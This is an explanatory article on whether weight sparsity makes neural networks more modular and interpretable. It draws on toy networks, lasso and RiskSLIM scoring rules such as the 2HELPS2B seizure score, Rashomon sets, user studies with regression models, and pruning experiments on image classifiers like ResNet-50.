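# Weight Sparsity, Modularity and the Interpretability of Neural Networks

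## What sparsity, modularity and interpretability mean in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which is a number set by training. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero for every input, so most of the possible connections are missing.

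Much of the interest in sparse networks comes from engineering. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, estimates that sparsity could improve computing and storage efficiency by up to a hundredfold. Another hope is that sparse networks will be easier to understand. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, and modularity is the degree to which a network divides into parts that can be studied separately. Whether sparse weights make a network more modular or easier to interpret, and how much capability it loses, depends a good deal on what one measures.

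### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. The function here is max(0, ·), known as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The network's six weights are +1 and −1 into h₁, −1 and +1 into h₂, and +1 from each of them into the output y. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. This network computes the distance between two numbers, so the inputs (5, 3) give h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2, and the inputs (3, 5) also give y = 2. Larger networks of this shape are called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs.

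In practice, training finds the weights, starting from random values and using a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far each output is from the known answer, and the training loss is the average over the examples. Suppose the output weight on h₁ were 0.8. For the inputs (5, 3), the network would return 1.6 instead of 2, a squared error of 0.16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −1.6, so raising the weight lowers the error. Increasing it by one tenth of the slope's size, to 0.96, brings the error below 0.01. Gradient descent repeats such steps, adjusting all the weights at once. Researchers often use a language model's loss as the measure of its capability, with lower being better.

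Most current language models are transformers, which combine MLP layers with attention layers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. This vector, the residual stream, passes from layer to layer, and its coordinates are called residual channels. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads compares a "query" computed at one token with "keys" computed at others, turns the match scores into proportions, and uses them to average a third set of numbers, the "values". An MLP layer then works on each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the stream rather than replacing it, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream at any depth as the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A zero in one of the weight matrices disconnects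 one neuron or attention channel from one residual channel.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

L0 and L1 describe how sparse a set of weights is. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. A neuron with the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02 has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 1.37.

Magnitude pruning lowers L0 by setting the smallest weights to zero. Pruning this neuron by half leaves 0.9 and −0.4. The method treats the size of a weight as a proxy for its importance, as *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. In a common version, researchers train the network fully, remove a portion of the weights, retrain with those held at zero, and repeat until few enough remain. The lottery ticket procedure also resets the surviving weights to values from early in training. The proxy can fail when inputs differ in scale. For example, a weight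 of 0.05 on an input that runs into the thousands matters more than a weight of 0.9 on an input that never exceeds one. Magnitude also gives no guidance in the distance network, where all six weights have the same size. Deleting the connection from x₂ to h₁ there changes the output for the inputs (5, 3) from 2 to 5.

An L1 penalty produces zeros during training. Gradient descent cannot easily minimise L0, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful slope. So the designer adds λ times the L1 to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. If the loss alone would put a weight at a, and rises as ½(w − a)² when the weight w moves away from there, then the best value under the penalty lies λ closer to zero, or exactly at zero if a was smaller than λ to begin with. With λ = 0.1, the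 four weights above become 0.8, −0.3, 0 and 0. The penalty therefore also shrinks the weights that survive, which pruning does not. (Plain gradient steps tend to leave the small weights hovering near zero, so implementations add a cutoff or a modified step.)

Activation sparsity is a different property, meaning that only a few neurons are active on any one input. The distance network has no zero weights, yet exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is active for any two unequal inputs. Changing the first layer to h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂) makes half of that layer's weights zero, but for any two positive inputs both neurons are active, and the network computes the sum of the inputs instead of the distance between them. A missing connection is missing for every input, whereas the set of inactive neurons changes from one input to the next, which is why *Sparsity in Deep Learning* calls per-example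 sparsity "ephemeral".

A mixture-of-experts model is often called sparse because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, count it as weight-dense, since almost all its weights are nonzero. They set weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately in their own models. About 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest model, and 1 activation in 4 is nonzero.

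A network can also have circuit sparsity, which the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines as most features having no connection to most other features. A feature is whatever represents a concept in the activations, and it may be a single neuron or a direction across many neurons. The weights don't have to look sparse. For example, if we describe the inputs of the distance network by their sum and difference instead of x₁ and x₂, both hidden neurons depend only on the difference. The two connections from the sum are then zero, although every original weight was nonzero. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity only if we treat the neurons and residual channels themselves as the features.

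### Modules, circuits and mixed neurons

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) defines clusterability as how well a network, treated as a weighted graph, divides into such groups. A functional module is a group of neurons that does one separable job.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes a case where structural and functional modularity mostly do not coincide. Two modules of 25 neurons each received an image of a different handwritten digit, and the task required them to exchange roughly one bit of information, namely whether the other digit was odd or even. The experiment varied the fraction of possible connections present between the modules. Even with only about one in nine present,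 which counts as highly modular on the standard structural score, each module specialised only weakly in its own digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules remained. This is a toy setting, but it shows that one cannot by default infer a network's function from its wiring.

The usual way to test a component's function is ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and seeing what stops working. Setting h₂ to zero in the distance network leaves the output correct whenever x₁ is the larger input, but makes it 0 whenever x₂ is larger. The result also depends on the replacement value. If h₂ averages 0.5 over the data, replacing it with that average makes the network return 2.5 for (5, 3), while replacing it with zero gives the correct answer of 2.

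Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs only one of two abilities and damage to another part impairs only the other. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test to small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For a pair of unrelated tasks, ablating sets of neurons in networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, gave a score of at most 0.08 on the paper's index of double dissociation. Ablating directions in the activation space instead raised the score to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular. So a network can have functional modules that can't be found by sorting its neurons into groups.

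A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour. For inputs where x₁ is larger, h₁ and its three connections are a circuit for computing the distance. Faithfulness is how accurately such an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs, rather than another that gives the same answers on the examples tried.

Circuits are hard to read when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports both kinds in the same layer. A leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some connections between interpretable components exist only because features share dimensions. These connections,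 called interference weights, are useless or harmful to the task. Superposition may not fully explain polysemanticity, since Barez and colleagues point to evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature. One common response to polysemanticity is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. This makes the description of the activations sparse but doesn't change the model's weights.

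### Why fewer connections might help, and why they might not

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts dense networks, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others, with a hypothetical sparse network in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections. Someone tracing a behaviour through the sparse network would have fewer paths to follow at each step. Gao and colleagues also argue that sparsity would change what training favours, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few residual channels has less scope to spread one concept over many of them.

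A network with few connections may still compute something obscure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, has released a set of very small models, *AlgZoo*, that illustrate this. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. The next one they studied at length has 432. It receives ten numbers one at a time and identifies the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers did not manage to explain it fully.

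ARC's standard is demanding, however. A good explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, and do so competitively with simply running the network on random samples. Someone could fall well short of that and still understand a lot about the network. ARC did work out five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network. These five have only a few strong connections, and they track running maxima of the sequence, some with a recent input left out. Most of the other eleven have denser connections. The example shows that a small number of weights does not guarantee understanding, but it gives some support to the idea that sparse wiring is easier to interpret where it occurs.

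### What researchers measure

Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum, which leaves open what the scale should be. Work on sparse networks uses at least five measures:

- The number of parts a person must read, such as the variables in a scoring rule or the nonzero weights behind a decision.
- How many neurons or features match a concept that people can name.
- How well the graph of weights divides into modules. A computer can calculate this without any human judgement, but the result does not establish what the modules do.
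- Circuit size at a fixed loss. Gao and colleagues prune a model to the smallest circuit that reaches a set loss on a simple task, count the connections left, and average over tasks. They concede that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability".
- Whether people do better with the model in hand, by predicting its outputs or by catching and fixing its mistakes.

A network can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The distance network has no zero weights, so it isn't sparse at all, but anyone who knows what it computes can predict every output.

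A model can do better on one half of the last measure without doing better on the other. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people who saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many input features they had and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. Visible workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

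## Sparse regressions and scoring rules that people can read

Statisticians used sparsity to make models readable long before anyone tried it on large neural networks. Their standard model, linear regression, is in effect a single neuron whose inputs already have names, such as age or blood pressure. Statisticians call its weights coefficients, and a zero coefficient removes a variable from the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of such models, defines a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. A regression on five variables usually meets that standard, but one on 200 variables does not, even though every coefficient is visible.

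### Best subset and the lasso

Suppose there are N examples and p variables, where xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in example i and yᵢ is the outcome. Ordinary regression chooses an intercept β₀ and coefficients β₁ to βₚ that minimise the sum of squared errors:

RSS(β) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)²

Best-subset selection adds a limit on L0:

minimise RSS(β) subject to at most k of the βⱼ being nonzero

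This states the aim directly, but the search is expensive. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 variables from 30, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, limited L1 instead:

minimise RSS(β) subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

This method is called the lasso. Lowering the limit t has the same effect as raising the penalty strength λ in the previous section. The problem is now convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and computers can solve it quickly.

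A small example shows why the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. If two unrelated variables are on the same scale and their best coefficients without any limit are 3 and 1, the error grows as (β₁ − 3)² + (β₂ − 1)². When t = 1.5, the permitted pairs form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the lasso solution is the corner (1.5, 0). At that corner, β₂ can grow only if β₁ shrinks by the same amount. Changing each by a small amount δ would lower the second error term by about 2δ but raise the first by about 3δ. The total error would increase, so β₂ stays at zero.

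Ridge regression, an older method, limits the sum of the squared coefficients. With β₁² + β₂² ≤ 1.5², the permitted pairs form a disc, which has no corners. Raising β₂ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the largest permitted β₁ by only about 0.003, so a small nonzero β₂ improves the fit more than the reduction in β₁ worsens it. The ridge solution is roughly (1.42, 0.47). Best subset with k = 1 gives (3, 0), which drops the same variable as the lasso but doesn't shrink the other coefficient.

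The lasso can give a relevant variable a coefficient of zero. Suppose that two variables are exact copies of each other and the model needs a total coefficient of 2 on them. The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) make identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so the lasso does not favour any of them. If the variables are near-copies, chance variation in the sample determines which one stays, and a new sample may reverse the choice. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated predictors among the situations where the lasso can give poor results. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, which is based on the squares of the coefficients, to the L1 penalty. The squares of (1, 1) add up to 2 and those of (2, 0) to 4, so the combined penalty favours keeping both copies. This makes the selection more stable but the model longer.

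### A seizure score that doctors add up by hand

A scoring rule goes further than the lasso by restricting the coefficients to small whole numbers, or points, so people can calculate a prediction without a computer. Expert panels wrote many of the scores in use, and statisticians often build others by fitting a regression and rounding its coefficients. But rounding can make a model much worse. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) rounded the coefficients of a regression fitted to records of a bank's marketing calls. Every coefficient except the intercept became zero, so the model gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account.

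Their own method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number rule directly. A rule adds up a score sᵢ = λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ for person i and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). The points λⱼ solve

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of nonzero λⱼ)

where yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, and each λⱼ is a whole number in a small range such as −5 to 5. The first term, the logistic loss, is large when the rule is confident and wrong. C₀ is the most loss that the method will accept in exchange for dropping one variable. The user can also cap the number of variables, or rule out models that contradict medical knowledge, such as one in which an earlier seizure lowers the risk of another.

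The algorithm splits the possible coefficients into regions. For each region it computes a lower bound on the objective, using linear approximations that never exceed the true loss. It discards any region whose bound is worse than the best rule found so far. Once no remaining region could contain a better rule, the algorithm has proved that its rule is optimal on the training data. Ustun and Rudin allowed 20 minutes per dataset. With a limit of five variables, the algorithm completed the proof on two of six public datasets. On a set of spam emails, the gap between the best rule and the bound was still 27.8%.

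Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B. It estimates the risk of a seizure in patients whose brain activity doctors are monitoring by continuous electroencephalography (EEG), and it has six items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
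| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity, or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| "Plus" features (superimposed rhythmic, sharp or fast activity) | 1 |

Discharges are bursts of abnormal electrical activity. Periodic ones recur at regular intervals, and lateralised ones occur on one side of the brain.

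Suppose a patient has had a seizure before and has an EEG showing lateralised periodic discharges at 2.5 Hz, with none of the other findings. The patient gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the type of discharge and one for its frequency, and the total of 3 corresponds to a 50% risk. If the discharges recurred at 1 Hz instead, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%. The published risks match the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(S − 3))), where S is the number of points, so the rule's intercept is −3. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

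*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The table compares the rule's predictions with how often patients had seizures in the two studies.

| Points | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
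| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | over 95% | 92% | |

The rule performed well in new patients. Its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed risk, was 2.7% in the original data and 4.0% in the new patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. The rule seems to underestimate the risk for patients who score two points, for whom the observed risk was 34% in both studies. The 2020 study recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for patients who score two or more points in the first hour.

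The 2017 paper reports seizures in 719 of 5,427 recordings and gives this as 12.52%, but the correct percentage is 13.2%. The group sizes in its calibration chart add up to 5,742, and 719 is 12.52% of that number, so the percentage probably comes from a larger version of the dataset. The discrepancy does not affect the points or the formula.

The arithmetic is easy, but finding the items takes a trained EEG reader. The 2020 study also had to specify which patterns count towards the frequency and "plus" items. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that whole-number coefficients alone do not make a score ready for clinical use. Identifying the inputs is harder when researchers fit a sparse linear layer to features that a neural network has learned, because those features come without names.

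### What a short rule costs in accuracy

AUC, a common measure of accuracy for risk models, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. 2HELPS2B has an AUC of 0.819. Struck and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with no rounding and no limit on size, which used 21 variables and reached 0.837.

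The doctors then asked for something even quicker to use. Ustun and Rudin trained a rule with at most four variables and several other restrictions, and it had an AUC of 0.801. Adding a fifth variable raised this to 0.816, but the doctors decided the gain did not justify the time needed to check another variable. The best of the rounding methods that met the same restrictions reached only 0.745. Someone who had tried only those methods would have blamed the rule's short length for a loss of accuracy that came mostly from a poor search.

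Some of the loss comes from merging findings that carry different risks. One item in the score gives one point for any of three patterns, but in the 2017 data, 44% of patients with lateralised periodic discharges had a seizure, compared with 28% of those with either of the other two.

Newer methods aim to use fewer rules or to optimize a different measure of performance. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scores by gradient boosting, which adds small rules one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. On classification tasks, its scores needed on average 60% fewer rules than those of AutoScore, an existing regression-based method, with competitive accuracy. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) keeps the whole-number points and the L0 penalty but replaces the logistic loss with net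 benefit, which counts the cases a score catches and subtracts a weighted count of false alarms, at the risk thresholds where someone would act.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Cynthia Rudin, one of RiskSLIM's inventors, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models like this rather than on black boxes explained afterwards, since the explanation may not match what the black box computes. A scoring rule needs no separate explanation because a doctor can see what each finding contributed. The doctor can also override the result if the patient has a condition that the rule omits.

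This would be a hard case to make if readable models were usually much less accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that often they need not be. Their argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is close to the best achievable:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L is the loss, f* is the best model in the class and ε is the extra loss the user will tolerate. The statistician Leo Breiman first noted that many different models can perform about equally well on the same task. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring these sets, summarises two reasons for this from the theoretical literature. Noise in the data makes the sets larger, and finite data cannot separate all the good models.

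A large Rashomon set need not contain a simple model, but Semenova and colleagues prove that it does if, roughly, every model in the class has a simple model close to it and the Rashomon set extends far enough around some member. These conditions are hard to check directly, so they suggest a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also recommends, of running several quite different algorithms on the data. If the algorithms perform similarly, a simple model of similar accuracy probably exists. The rule rests only on a correlation, and it gives little reason to expect an accurate simple model for tasks such as recognising objects from raw pixels, where neural networks far outperform linear models.

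Finding the whole set takes a lot of computation even for small models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that approximates it for sparse decision trees, which predict through a short series of questions. The algorithm usually recovers almost all of the set, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. A user can then look through the good trees and pick one that fits what they know about the problem.

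However, when there are many good models, any conclusion drawn from a single one is weaker. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on as many as 20%. This happens when they are wrong about different people. The choice between two equally accurate rules can therefore decide what happens to someone.

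The list of selected variables can be unstable too. When Ustun and Rudin fitted penalised logistic regressions to five overlapping portions of the seizure data, the number of variables ranged from 20 to 35, though some of this variation may come from differences in the penalty settings. The AUC varied much less, from 0.829 to 0.869. So a sparse model's accuracy can be fairly reliable even when its choice of variables is not. This matters little to a doctor who only wants a risk estimate, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know what causes seizures.

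### The illusion of sparsity

Economists often have hundreds of possible predictors and want to know which few matter. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) examines whether data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance support such a short list. Its model allows each coefficient to be exactly zero, without assuming in advance that most are, and shrinks the rest. Fitting the model to the data gives a probability for each possible selection of predictors.

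The probability was usually spread over a wide range of models, many of them with many predictors, rather than concentrated on one sparse model. In an earlier version by Giannone and colleagues, a clear pattern of sparsity appeared only when they strongly favoured very small models from the start. A lasso would still have returned a short list of predictors on the same data, because its penalty produces zeros whether or not the underlying relationship is sparse.

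Tibshirani developed the lasso from an earlier method, Breiman's garotte, which shrinks the coefficients of an ordinary regression, some of them to zero. According to *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, the garotte predicted about as well as ridge regression in Breiman's simulations, except when the true model had many small nonzero coefficients.

The economic results are compatible with Rudin's claim. If many models predict almost equally well, a short one may be among them, even though the data do not show that it is the best. Giannone and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat that short model as evidence of which variables matter. It doesn't rule out using the model to make predictions, although the user would have to check how much accuracy it loses.

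### Experiments on people using small and large models

None of this establishes that people make better decisions with a short model. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that people could predict a small visible model more easily but did not use it any better, tested this directly. The participants were members of the public, recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The smaller of the two models was:

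price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model used the same two coefficients and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the model was presented.

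People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers tested whether people would catch the formula's errors on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it values every bathroom at $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

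Three further experiments looked for the cause:

- With 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the results were much the same.
- With 1,000 participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the model, visible coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting its errors.
- With 800 participants, half of whom saw a warning about the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared among those who saw the warning.

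These results suggest that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. The size of the model had no strong effect on whether people caught its mistakes. But in the first two experiments, the eight-feature model with visible coefficients gave the worst results for predicting the model's output, following the model and estimating prices. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could tell which model was more accurate.

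More recent experiments have varied transparency but not size, with mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people worked with predictions from a model that was either visible or hidden. Those with the visible model made slightly smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a clearer benefit for people marking arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Compared with opaque assistance, transparent assistance improved their F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms, by 18% on average. The improvement was about 30% when they used the assistance for quality control.

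The apartment experiments tested laypeople with a single kind of model, so specialists who use the same rule every day might do better. The researchers benefited more from the visible coefficients than their participants did. They saw from the formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this flaw to design the unusual apartments. They point out that the flaw would have been harder to find in a black box.

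## A ResNet-50 pruned to a tenth of its weights

The variables in a scoring rule have names before anyone fits the model. The neurons inside an image classifier don't, so researchers first have to find out which of them respond to something a person would recognise. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted such neurons in a large classifier while removing more and more of its weights. They considered three hypotheses:

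- Pruning has no effect on interpretability until it removes so many weights that accuracy falls.
- Pruning improves interpretability, because unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function underneath.
- Pruning reduces interpretability, because a network with fewer weights must compress its concepts into forms that are harder to detect.

The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it outputs a grid of activations, called an activation map, rather than a single number.

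### How network dissection labels a unit

The measure of interpretability came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It treats each unit as a detector that outlines one concept, and compares the outline with existing labels. The labels come from Broden, a set of images that covers more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method works as follows:

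1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above that level. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels L labelled as a given concept, adding up over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

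This score, the intersection over union, is 1 if the mask and the label always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if it scored above 0.05 for some concept. (The original threshold was 0.04.)

Suppose a unit's masks cover 2,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 4,600 pixels and the score is 400/4,600, or 0.087, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80% of its mask lies on other things. The threshold has to be low because the masks are small. If a concept fills 10% of all pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely inside the concept can still score only about 0.05.

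Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the labels of units that people could interpret in AlexNet, an older network. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

They also rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random. This mixes the units but loses no information, since reversing the rotation afterwards would restore the original classifications. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The count therefore measures how well concepts line up with individual units, not how much information the network contains. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that overlap does not establish what a unit does. A unit may respond to dogs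 without the network using it to recognise them, and testing whether it does requires an intervention such as ablation.

### Removing a fifth of the weights at a time

Frankle and Bau pruned the network by the lottery ticket procedure, named after the hypothesis that a large network contains a small "winning" subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. They trained ResNet-50 fully, set the smallest 20% of its weights to zero, reset the others to their values at an early point in training, and trained again. They repeated this cycle on the remaining weights. (The paper describes removing the largest weights, apparently by mistake, since the methods it cites remove the smallest.) Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, of the weights, and ten rounds leave 10.7%. Resetting the weights allows the smaller network to learn new features instead of repairing the old ones.

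They examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find concepts such as objects and scenes, and ran three trials from different random starting weights. In all three, the numbers of interpretable units and distinct concepts stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained. Accuracy also matched the original network's up to that point. Both then declined, slowly at first. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, and it fell more steeply after that. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

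The results therefore supported the hypothesis of no effect. Removing weights that the network did not need for accuracy neither reduced this kind of interpretability nor made more units interpretable.

The individual units changed more than the totals. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So around 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, and other units must have become interpretable to keep the total nearly steady. It is hard to say how much of this change pruning caused, because retraining the full network from the same early point might also have changed some units, and the paper does not report that comparison.

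### Why sparsity might still help

The experiment tested only moderate sparsity. About one weight in six remained when interpretability began to fall, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest transformer that Gao and colleagues trained. A unit that started with 500 incoming weights would still have 84 on average, which is a lot to trace by hand.

The number of units also stayed fixed, because the procedure removed only connections. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole units could have a different effect. It might leave the network less room for intermediate concepts, or it might remove only unneeded units, which would raise the proportion of remaining units that are interpretable.

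More importantly, network dissection scores only activations. Two networks with identical activation maps get identical scores, even if each unit depends on ten others in one network and on hundreds in the other. So it can't detect the main benefit people hope to get from sparse wiring, which is having fewer paths to follow. It also doesn't test whether the wiring divides into modules, which clusterability measures.

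Finally, the networks were trained only for accuracy, not interpretability, and the pruning started from a dense network that had already learned its features. Networks trained to be sparse from the start might learn different ones.

### Later tests on image classifiers

Some later experiments found more interpretable units after pruning, but it is unclear what the gains mean. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, pruned a smaller network, ResNet-18, in eight rounds of 40% each. Unlike Frankle and Bau, they reset the surviving weights all the way to their random starting values. They labelled the neurons before retraining, using a method that matches activations to words without hand-drawn outlines. The share of interpretable neurons rose from round to round, although the only change to the starting network was that more of its weights were zero.

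Training affects which weights are deleted, so the pattern of zeros can preserve some of what the network learned. But the new matches included simple concepts such as colours, while the number of texture neurons fell. The networks that Khan and colleagues scored were also untrained apart from the deletions. After retraining, accuracy fell from 94.32% for the full network to 91.18% for the most heavily pruned one.

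In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) found a similar problem with another automated score. It estimates how well someone could predict a unit's response to new images after seeing images that activate it strongly or weakly. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the correlation between this score and the fraction of weights removed was only 0.092. Some networks with 0.1% accuracy also scored highly, which is possible because a unit can respond predictably to a colour even when the network's answers are useless.

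Attribution maps mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the attribution fell inside the object's outline. Accuracy and attribution both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and at 25.8% in ResNet-50, but one of the two vision transformers they tested had no sparsity at which both improved. People's judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. Cassano and colleagues report that *Less Is More* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that light pruning improved perceived explainability and heavy pruning reduced it.

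Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report a case where pruning made a network less interpretable but barely changed its accuracy. They pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes and extracted the patterns that mattered most for recognising parachutes. In the full network these were mainly bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards they increasingly included water and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy went from 84.15% to 83.99%. Frankle and Bau, by contrast, found that interpretability and accuracy decline together. The parachute result rests on a visual inspection of one class, and one type of attribution map became more faithful at 50–70% pruning, so not every measure in the study worsened.

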